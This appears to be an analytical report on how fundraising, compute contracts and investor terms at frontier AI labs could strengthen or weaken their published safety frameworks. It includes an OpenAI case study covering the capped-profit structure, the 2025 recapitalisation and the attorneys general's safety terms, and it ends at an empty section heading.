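# Capital Raising and the Credibility of Frontier AI Labs' Safety Commitments

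## How frontier labs raise money and what they promise about safety

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training these models takes enormous computing capacity. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that training a current model cost close to $1 billion and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, cites those figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money from outsiders, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams draw on their companies' advertising profits.

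The same companies publish promises about how they will handle dangerous models. The main document is usually a safety framework, a policy on how to test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards those capabilities require. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. These policies began as voluntary documents, and they matter because few other rules apply. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats voluntary lab commitments as the governance in effect for the most capable systems.

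Investors fund frontier labs because they expect revenue, and a promise to hold back a model can reduce that revenue. Whether this tension changes what labs promise depends partly on what each kind of funder gets in return.

### Where the money comes from

A private company raises money in funding rounds, in which it sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round, at a post-money valuation (the value of the whole company, new money included) of $965 billion, according to Gunderson Dettmer (2026), a law firm that acted for several of the investors. The company does not have to repay this money. Investors get it back by selling their shares, so they need the company to be worth more later. They usually receive a contract along with the shares. The US venture capital association, NVCA (2025), lists the most common terms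 in its model agreement as rights to receive information about the company, to have the company register their shares for public sale, and to buy into later rounds. Large investors often negotiate a board seat too.

Cloud-linked investments come with more conditions. In these deals, a cloud or chip company invests in a lab, and the lab agrees to buy that company's services or chips. FTC staff examined three such partnerships, Microsoft with OpenAI and both Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and found that the labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The investors received equity and a share of revenue. They also gained varying degrees of influence over the labs. At least one received advance notice of important decisions, and Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. One investor saw weekly revenue trends. In at least one partnership,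 the lab could not release a new model on its own service before putting it on the partner's cloud.

Votes are a small part of this influence, at least at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Conditions on future payments look more important. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes two of them from the company's stock market filing. Google will provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030, but it can defer some of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each released when Anthropic reaches a computing capacity milestone. Anthropic reports that it has historically beaten the revenue targets, though it blacked out the figures in the published contracts. On their face, these conditions concern growth rather than safety, but a lab that kept a major model off the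 market for long could miss them.

The categories also overlap, which makes financing decisions harder to date. GIC (2026), the Singaporean state investor that co-led part of the Series H round, counted $15 billion of earlier commitments from large cloud companies within the $65 billion. That matches the roughly $10 billion and $5 billion of shares that Google and Amazon had agreed to buy in March and April. If it is the same money, nearly a quarter of the "May" round was committed weeks or months earlier.

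Under a compute purchase commitment, the lab pays money out instead of receiving it. It contracts to buy a set amount of computing capacity over future years, whether or not it needs it. Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies on such terms, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The suppliers get predictable income but no voting rights in the lab. Anthropic pays as they deliver the capacity, under terms that run into the 2030s, and can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

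Debt must be repaid by a set date, and lenders are paid before shareholders. Some of the labs' borrowing differs from an ordinary bank loan. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which the chip company Broadcom accepts notes from Anthropic instead of cash as rent for its equipment. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a defined breach period. Each quarter's interest is added to the principal, so Anthropic pays nothing at first but owes more later. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that would have converted into shares if not for a 12% cap on Amazon's ownership.

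Employee share sales bring the lab no money, because staff are selling shares they already own, either to investors while the company is private or on the stock exchange once it is public. They still belong on the list because the people who write and apply a safety policy may have much of their wealth in the company's shares, and would then lose money if its valuation fell.

The last step is the initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company must first file a registration document, the S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, offers the public shares with one vote each, but a single share held by its co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects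 a majority of the board. Public shareholders therefore have little formal power, but they can sell their shares, and a listed company must report its results to them every quarter.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. If funders put pressure on safety promises at such a company, the pressure more likely comes from contracts already signed and a valuation that assumes fast growth than from a need for cash.

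### Four kinds of safety promise

The loosest promises are statements of principle. In the Seoul AI Business Pledge of May 2024, technology companies "affirm the importance of the values of Safety, Innovation, and Inclusivity" (*Seoul AI Business Pledge*, "The World and Japan" Database, 2024). It is hard to think of an act that would clearly violate this statement, so nobody can check whether a company is keeping to it or tell when a company has dropped it.

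A commitment to test and publish constrains a lab more, because outsiders can see whether it released a report. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to publishing the scope and results of its tests for major deployments. It is harder for outsiders to judge how good the tests were. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but it depends on those companies for access to their models. Labs can usually rewrite these commitments themselves, except for the part that law now covers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

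Labs also tie safeguards to capability thresholds, with promises of the form "if our model can do this, we will first do that". The thresholds vary widely. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force in December 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. xAI instead required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry in an internal test. An outsider with access to the test could check xAI's rule quickly, but might learn little about real danger from a pass. Anthropic's threshold is much closer to the harm that worries people, but the company has to judge for itself whether a model has crossed it. Google DeepMind's framework lets it accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches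 what protects comparable models, so the strength of its safeguard depends partly on what its rivals do.

Pause commitments are the most demanding kind, because the lab promises to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development of a model at the highest risk level, "Critical", until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Amazon promises only to withhold release, so it can continue training. Anthropic's RSP included a promise to pause training, but the company dropped it in February 2026.

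### Inside a safety framework

METR found nine recurring parts across the twelve policies. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give a timetable for testing, and nine state conditions for halting a release. Eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to full elicitation, which means testing that draws out everything the model can do, for example by undoing its training to refuse dangerous requests.

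Every company described how it might change its policy, but a third didn't say when they would stop developing a model. The counts also make the weaker policies look stronger than they are. The eight companies that METR counts as addressing a halt to development include Anthropic, whose rule is far more specific, and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which qualifies because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

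Control over the policies lies mostly with the companies, as these four examples from December 2025 show.

| Policy | Who decides whether safeguards suffice | Who can change the policy | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Third-party review about once a year, of procedure only |
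| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group | Company leadership, after a recommendation from the same group | Third-party tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | An internal governance function | Google DeepMind, with review by corporate governance bodies | Company aims to inform governments of an unmitigated, material risk |
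| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A leadership team | Meta, which expects to revise it as the technology develops | External experts join risk assessments "where appropriate" |

OpenAI's chief executive can accept the remaining risk and release a model even after the safety group has advised against it. Anthropic's management had to consult a separate body, the company's trust, on a change of policy, but did not need its approval.

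### The Seoul commitments

Most of these frameworks trace back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The commitments are separate from the business pledge made the next day. Sixteen companies had agreed to them at the time of the announcement, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

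*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, requires much more than publication. Companies must set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how they will stay below them. They promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk under the threshold. But each company picks its own thresholds and assesses its own models against them. The commitments also let a company's approach "evolve" if the company publicly explains why, and they contain no penalties.

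Labs can break, replace or weaken a safety promise, and these outcomes are easy to confuse. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the signatories have published, lists Mistral AI among six companies without a framework. Mistral was one of the original sixteen signatories and the deadline has passed, so it broke the promise. Samsung replaced the promised document with one on a different subject, a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. If the signatories had agreed before Paris to give themselves another two years, they would have weakened the promise without breaking it. A lab that rewrites its own policy before a rule applies does the same, and it can truthfully report that it has never violated the policy.

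### Timing, strength and credibility

To ask whether money affects promises, one has to be able to compare promises. Three properties matter here.

Timing means when a lab publishes or changes a promise relative to a funding event, such as the close of a round or the filing of an S-1. Both dates are less exact than they look, because investors negotiate before a round becomes public and staff draft a policy long before the lab publishes it.

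The strength of a safety commitment depends on four components of its text: scope (which models and risks it covers), trigger (what finding sets it off), consequence (what the lab must then do) and amendment (who can change it, and with what notice). The old pause rule in Anthropic's RSP was strong on all four. It covered models capable enough to need a defined level of protection against theft. If tests during training gave evidence that a model was that capable, the lab had to stop training until the protection was in place. Any change to the rule needed the board's approval and had to be published before it took effect. NVIDIA's phrase "when necessary" specifies none of the four components.

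A commitment is credible if others can expect a company to keep it because breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it would. A court might penalise the company, or customers and staff might leave. Rost borrows a useful test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability requires information about what an organisation did, a forum where it must justify itself, and someone able to impose consequences. Reviews like METR's provide some of the information and, to a lesser extent, a forum, but a purely voluntary promise largely lacks anyone who can impose consequences. A strong commitment can therefore be less credible than a weak one. A lab may lose little by deleting a very strictly worded pause commitment, whereas a modest duty to publish becomes quite credible once a state can fine the company for ignoring it.

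The claim to test is that labs weaken their safety promises more often near funding events than at other times, and that they do so because of what funders require or expect. Changes might instead be spread evenly over time, or labs might strengthen their promises near funding events as often as they weaken them. Even if weakening does cluster around funding events, evidence from internal documents and the people involved might show that the cause was a rival's release, a new law, government pressure, or a rule that had turned out not to work. It would also count against the claim if Google DeepMind and Meta, which do not depend on outside funding rounds, loosened their policies in the same way and at the same pace.

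Policy changes will often fall close to fundraising events by chance, because the labs now raise money almost continuously. Anthropic's events in 2026 included the Broadcom notes on 31 March, the Series H announcement on 28 May and the S-1 on 26 October. The periods within thirty days of these three dates cover about half the year, so a policy change on a randomly chosen day would have roughly an even chance of falling in one of them.

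## How raising money could strengthen or weaken a safety promise

The date of a policy change is weak evidence of its cause, so it helps to first work out how financing could affect a promise and what evidence each route would leave. Five routes are plausible. A lab might promise more before a raise to attract investors, customers or staff. After the money arrives, it might find the promise too expensive to keep. Fixed payments and a high valuation might make any delay cost more. Investors might press managers directly. Or the money might strengthen the promise, because a lab with plenty of cash can afford to wait and a reputation for safety can be valuable.

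### When a lab keeps its promise

One simple condition covers all five. Suppose a lab has promised to pause if its safeguards are not ready, and tests show that they are not. Let C be the cost of the pause and L the loss from breaking the promise. A lab that considers only its own interests keeps the promise when

C < L

C is the revenue lost to the delay, minus any spending the lab saves by pausing, plus the cost of any funding it has to replace or wait for. L includes the loss of customers and staff, damage to the lab's reputation and any legal penalty. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, are for a three-month pause at the same lab before and after a funding round.

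| | Before the round | After, with fixed computing contracts | After, with flexible contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | 600 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Computing costs saved | −400 | −300 | −1,000 |
| Emergency borrowing or delayed investor payments | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cost of the pause (C) | 300 | 1,300 | 500 |
| Loss from breaking the promise (L) | 500 | 900 | 900 |
| Outcome | Keeps it | Breaks it | Keeps it |

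The funding round lets the lab grow, so it has more customers to lose if it breaks its safety promise, and the loss from breaking it (L) rises. If the lab's computing contracts are fixed, the cost of keeping the promise (C) rises faster, because the lab must pay even for capacity it isn't using. If the contracts are flexible, the lab raises the same amount and still keeps its promise. In this example, the lab's purchase commitments matter more than the amount it raised.

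Legal penalties barely affect the result. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to labs' policies. With fixed contracts, a penalty would have to exceed $400 million to change the lab's decision.

A lab can also rewrite the promise before it has to pause. Suppose the lab with fixed contracts would lose trust worth $200 million by deleting its pause rule. If it sees a 10% chance of needing to pause in the coming year, keeping the rule has an expected cost of $90 million, which is 10% of the $900 million it would lose by breaking the rule, so it keeps the rule. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost is $450 million and the lab deletes the rule, although its finances have not changed.

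The condition assumes that a lab is a single calculating actor, but its managers may keep an expensive promise because they believe in it, especially if the founders hold enough votes to ignore other shareholders.

### Promising more before a raise

Investors, customers and recruits cannot easily see how careful a lab is, so a careful lab has a reason to show them. Whether a published promise can do that depends on how much a careless lab would lose by publishing the same one.

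*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when an action can reveal a hidden quality. In its model, employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, and it doesn't make anyone more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Workers who get no education keep 1. After paying for 1.5 units, a less productive worker would keep only 0.5, while a more productive worker would keep 1.25. Only the more productive workers therefore buy the education, and employers can tell the two groups apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would have the same effect. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers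 would learn nothing from it.

A pause promise is a poor signal by Spence's test, because a careful lab and a careless one both give up almost nothing on the day they publish it. Letting an outside body block releases would be a better signal, because a lab that expects to pass the body's tests gives up less than a lab that doesn't. Public promises can still work if breaking them does enough harm to whoever made them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models as costly signals on the grounds that whoever makes them suffers political, reputational or financial harm for backing down. That harm is L in the condition above, so such a promise informs investors only if they already expect L to be large.

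Statements that cost nothing to make, which economists call cheap talk, can also carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. The sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the message can be more informative when the two sides' goals are closer. Suppose a lab knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100. A regulator wants restrictions set at exactly that level, and the lab wants them 10 points lower. If every level is equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the lab can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 70. With a gap of 2 points, it could use five grades. With a gap of 25 points or more, nothing it said would be informative.

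The cheap-talk model fits a lab's test reports better than its promises, because a report describes something the lab already knows. Under the model, the lab's risk reports would become vaguer or less believable if a large raise widened the gap between what the lab wants and what the public wants. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, has described pressure within the company to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities.

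There is direct evidence that companies say more before they sell shares, but it comes from ordinary listed firms. *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) studied only 41 small firms making seasoned offerings, in which a company already on the stock market sells more shares. The firms sharply increased their disclosure starting six months before the offering, especially in the categories where they had the most discretion. The increase remained after the study controlled for current and future earnings, and it tended to be largest where existing shareholders were also selling. The firms did not make forward-looking statements more often, which securities law discouraged before an offering.

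Later share prices suggest that some of this was hype. At firms with steady disclosure, prices rose before the offering, dipped slightly at the announcement and moved normally afterwards. Prices also rose at firms that had greatly increased their disclosure, but they fell much further at the announcement, and returns stayed poor. Lang and Lundholm think the hype may have got these firms cheaper capital.

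Jo and Kim (2007), in *Disclosure frequency and earnings management*, found a similar split in a much larger sample of 1,431 offerings between 1990 and 1997. Firms that consistently disclosed a lot inflated their reported earnings less, and their shares performed better after the offering, than firms whose disclosure rose only temporarily. Jo and Kim counted about 103,000 press releases without judging their content, and neither study looked at promises about future conduct. Studies of biotech companies, which also raise large sums before their products are proven, offer a closer comparison.

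If labs use safety promises to help raise money, new or stronger promises should appear in the months before a funding round, mostly on subjects where the lab is free to choose its words, and should fade afterwards. A promise that survives several rounds is better evidence of real intent than one that appears just before a round.

A stock market listing may differ from other ways of raising money for legal reasons. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* describes US "gun-jumping" provisions, which limit what a company may freely disclose during a loosely defined quiet period, thought to begin when it first considers an offering. A lab that says little about safety before listing may just be following its lawyers' advice.

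### After the money arrives

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why a sensible government may fail to carry out a sensible plan, a problem known as time inconsistency. In their flood plain example, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, which a government could achieve if people believed it would never build flood defences. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government puts up dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem, because the prospect of one encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone use it. In both cases the promise is valuable because it changes what people do, and by the time it has to be kept, they have already acted. Kydland and Prescott stress that this can happen even if policymakers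 are not stupid, evil or short-sighted. They recommend simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and arrangements that make the rules slow to change, such as a two-year delay before new ones take effect.

A promise to pause may help a lab hire researchers who worry about AI risk, win cautious customers or persuade a government to hold off regulating. Once those people have acted, the lab has had much of the benefit and still faces the cost of pausing, even if its managers meant the promise when they published it.

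People may build houses on a flood plain even if the government says it won't protect them, because they expect it to build flood defences once the houses are there. Investors may similarly pay for data centres without ever believing a lab's safety promise, because they expect that the lab will have a strong reason to use the data centres once they exist. If so, their decision to fund a lab with a strict safety policy doesn't show that they accepted the policy.

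Repeated fundraising should weaken this effect. Spence's model concerns people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas frontier labs return to investors repeatedly. A lab that drops a promise after one round could find it harder to raise money in the next, provided that investors cared about the promise. If time inconsistency is at work, labs should weaken their promises after a round closes, even without new discoveries about risk. The effect should be strongest when the lab no longer needs the people the promise was meant to win over, and weakest where the policy is hard to amend.

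### Fixed obligations and high valuations

A lab with large fixed payments needs revenue to arrive on time. In late 2025 OpenAI had roughly $13 billion in annual revenue but had committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing capacity. CSET linked OpenAI's move into advertising and shopping to the need to close that gap. This is evidence that financial obligations influence a lab's choice of products, but not that they influence its safety rules.

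A pause could lower a lab's valuation by reducing investors' expectations, and the same percentage drop costs shareholders more when the valuation is high. If a pause reduced Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion by 2%, shareholders would lose about $19 billion on paper, compared with $1 billion at a company worth $50 billion. The lab doesn't pay this loss, and part of it reflects lost revenue, so counting both in full would overstate the cost of pausing. But employees who own shares would lose money on paper, and the lab would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount later.

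On this account, the timing of a funding round matters less than how much the lab owes and how hard those obligations are to change. Promises should weaken when a lab signs large contracts or when payments fall due, even if it sells no shares that month. Promises should hold up better at a lab that can cut its computing bill. Promises that can delay a major release are most at risk, while promises to publish test results should survive because they are easy to keep.

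### Pressure from investors

Investors can also ask for what they want and refuse to join the next round if they don't get it. This pressure should leave evidence in contracts, messages, board minutes or testimony. It could weaken a promise before a round closes, as a condition of the deal, whereas we would expect a lab using its promise as a signal to strengthen it at that point.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a broad version of this case in July 2024. They argued from four premises that safety frameworks would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient" (quoted in Gallagher).

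1. A lab must stay at the frontier to matter, and the computing power this takes is so expensive that only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors can pay for it.
2. These funders want profit. A listed company that spent billions on a model which a lab might withhold for altruistic reasons would be acting unwisely, and might breach its duty to its own shareholders.
3. Funders can enforce their wishes, because they can take their money and computing capacity to a less cautious lab.
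4. Nobody outside the lab can enforce a safety framework, and public pressure is too weak to do the job.

Hermle and Leicht conclude that even a lab with sincere safety aims has to behave like any other profit-maximizing company, and that people who want safer AI should focus on legislation. They add that such a company would still publish a framework because it eases the pressure for regulation and lets the industry frame the debate.

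The premise about cost has held up well, but it doesn't determine who has more bargaining power. Anthropic buys from three cloud companies and had $131 billion available when it filed for its listing, so no single supplier can easily dictate terms to it. A young lab with one backer is far more vulnerable to that kind of pressure.

The claim about what funders will tolerate is too strong. Investors put billions into OpenAI while it capped their profits, and into Anthropic although its legal form allows it to weigh public benefit against returns. Safety can also be profitable, since customers want reliable products and a serious accident would be expensive. Hermle and Leicht accept that safety and profit often coincide, but expect a race to make larger risks worth taking. They could also reply that investors tolerated these structures because they didn't expect the structures to last.

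The main example of funders' power is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft came close to taking over much of the company's staff and computing capacity. The episode shows how much leverage a funder can have, but the dispute was about who should run the company. No funder was asking OpenAI to drop a rule from its safety framework.

Of Hermle and Leicht's claims, the one about enforcement is now the most out of date. They cited Meta, which had no safety framework and seemed to suffer little for it, but Meta has since published one. State law now attaches small penalties to some commitments. A lab that drops a promise may also lose staff, or face claims that it misled customers and investors.

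A surviving promise also can't refute the argument, because the argument's defenders can always say that the promise has not become inconvenient yet. The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* makes a similarly sweeping prediction that, within the limits of the law, profit "will win every time" over a company's principles. The useful test is a promise that has become expensive and that investors want the lab to drop. If the lab keeps it, the strong version of the argument is wrong, but if the lab drops it, one still has to show that investors were the reason.

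### How money could protect a promise

A lab that is short of cash may not survive a long pause, but after a large raise, the same pause may only reduce its growth. Money also pays for safety staff, testing and security, which make it more likely that safeguards are ready on time and no pause is needed.

A reputation for safety can also bring in revenue. Banks, hospitals and governments have reasons to prefer a supplier they trust, and each such customer gives a lab more to lose by breaking a promise. Policy partly determines how strong these rewards are. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, recommends three measures that would make carelessness more expensive or care more profitable: clearer legal liability for AI incidents, support for AI insurance markets, and government purchasing that favours safe and secure systems.

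If having cash helps labs keep their safety promises, they are likely to weaken those promises when money is running out and keep or strengthen them after a raise. Any improvement should last, unlike a promise made to impress investors. It should be clearest at labs that haven't tied up their new money in fixed spending commitments, as in the last column of the table.

### Rival explanations

Five other causes could produce a change of policy near a funding event. Each predicts something that financing alone does not.

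| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Competition | The change follows a rival's release or a rival's looser policy, and labs that don't depend on outside investors make similar changes |
| Approaching thresholds | The change comes as test results near a limit, and affects the rules for that capability |
| New law | Several labs revise their documents around the date a law takes effect, whether or not they are raising money |
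| Government pressure | The change follows a demand, threat or contract from officials, and concerns the uses they care about |
| Learning | The lab replaces a rule that failed in practice, explains the failure, and may tighten other rules at the same time |

The effect of raising money on a safety promise is hard to separate from the effect of competition, because a pause hurts a lab more when its customers and investors can switch to a rival. Google DeepMind and Meta offer the best comparison, since they face the same rivals without needing funding rounds.

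A lab may raise money and weaken its safety policy around the same time without the funding having caused the change. A much more capable model can lead to both, because it attracts investors and brings the lab closer to the point where its policy would require a pause. Test results from before the funding round would help show whether this had happened, if the lab released them.

Whatever its real motive, a lab that replaces a safety rule has most reason to say it learned that the old rule was flawed, because that is the most flattering explanation. The explanation is more convincing if staff or outside reviewers described the flaw well before the rule threatened to delay a product, and more convincing still if the new rule addresses the same danger in a way that outsiders can check.

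## OpenAI, 2019 to 2025: investment terms, profit caps and the revised Preparedness Framework

OpenAI is a useful first case because some of its investments came with written conditions about who controls the company and who receives its profits. OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, two weeks after it announced the largest of these investments. The case therefore allows a comparison between a structural change that investors asked for and a revision to the safety framework that happened around the same time.

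### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised about $137 million in cash donations. By 2019 it expected to need around $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI (2024) defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers would not provide billions of dollars without the prospect of a financial return. OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and limited how much investors could earn from it.

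OpenAI (2019) capped returns for first-round investors in its new company at 100 times their investment. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its principles for building AGI safely and for everyone's benefit, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. They had no vote on management decisions. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake in the company, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

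The cap was looser than it sounds, because a limit of 100 times the investment matters only if the company succeeds on an extraordinary scale. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor, and later investors got lower ones. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, notes that chief executive Sam Altman described the cap as "single digits" in 2021. It also cites press reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in about four years.

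Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had invested about $13 billion in total by early 2023. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from that time set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the investment. Microsoft therefore expected a large profit even with a cap on its returns.

OpenAI's need for money changed its plans well before it changed the company's structure again. In 2019 OpenAI hoped to create safe AGI first and only then work out how to earn a return. OpenAI later explained that by 2020 it had to show its technology could make money sooner in order to raise more capital, so it built its first product. The earlier plan was a hope rather than a safety promise, but OpenAI gives fundraising as the reason for dropping it.

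### Money that depended on a new structure

On 2 October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to CSET (2024), it told investors it would become a more traditional for-profit company within two years. Reports differ on what would happen if it did not. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back. The Peak, citing documents seen by The New York Times, reported that the investment would turn into debt. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reported that some investors could renegotiate or withdraw their money. In all three accounts, keeping the old structure would have put at risk money OpenAI had already received.

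That December, OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. This corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI said it needed the change because investors, at this scale, "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance its mission.

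The next investors made a larger sum conditional on the restructuring. On 31 March 2025 OpenAI announced $40 billion of new funding at a post-money valuation of $300 billion, in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). The Japanese investment company SoftBank led the round and published the main terms in *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion more in December if it had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026. Otherwise the second payment would be $10 billion, which would halve the total to $20 billion.

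SoftBank's published condition was about OpenAI's economic waterfall, the order in which the company pays out its profits. It did not require the nonprofit to give up control, and it did not mention safety.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, following talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. But it still planned to remove the profit caps and give everyone ordinary shares. Altman argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI company might dominate, but not in a world with many strong ones. Competition does make enormous profits less likely, but if investors had been sure that profits would never reach the caps, they would have had little reason to want them removed. OpenAI's statement in December about what investors needed explains the change more directly.

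### What the attorneys general secured

State attorneys general supervise charities, so two of them had a say in OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, a week after the $6.6 billion funding round. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) credits pressure from Jennings and California's Rob Bonta for OpenAI's decision to leave the nonprofit in control.

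OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, after both officials agreed not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion, according to board chair Bret Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). Microsoft received 27%, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its own share of the funding on 26 December, according to its announcement, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

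The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains these safety terms, most of which Delaware also announced:

- On safety and security matters, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit's board and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
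- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The nonprofit must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

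The nonprofit's board granted the committee its powers in September 2024, and the memorandum describes the power to halt releases as one the committee already had. The attorneys general made these powers harder to remove. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fixed penalty, but it gives an outside authority a way to enforce the promise. The committee's power also does not depend on the wording of the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI cannot remove it by loosening the framework's thresholds.

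Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had criticised the plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal but worse than the original structure in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The mission used to come first in every decision but now does so only on safety and security. The nonprofit also lost its right to profits above the caps and its right to govern AGI.

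The campaign also doubted that the safety committee would be fully independent. With one exception, the same people sat on both boards, although within a year OpenAI must have at least two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board. Part of the committee's authority also rests on a document that OpenAI has not published. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt it to favour speed over caution. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

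The restructuring has since survived a legal challenge. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, asked a federal court to reverse it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury sided with Altman in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Funders did not ask for the safety terms, but their deadline may have helped the officials get them. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it did not restructure in time, which gave it a strong reason to accept the officials' conditions instead of fighting them in court. Neither attorney general has described using the deadline this way. If the deadline did help, OpenAI's need for money made one of its safety commitments more credible by giving government officials leverage.

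### The two versions of the Preparedness Framework

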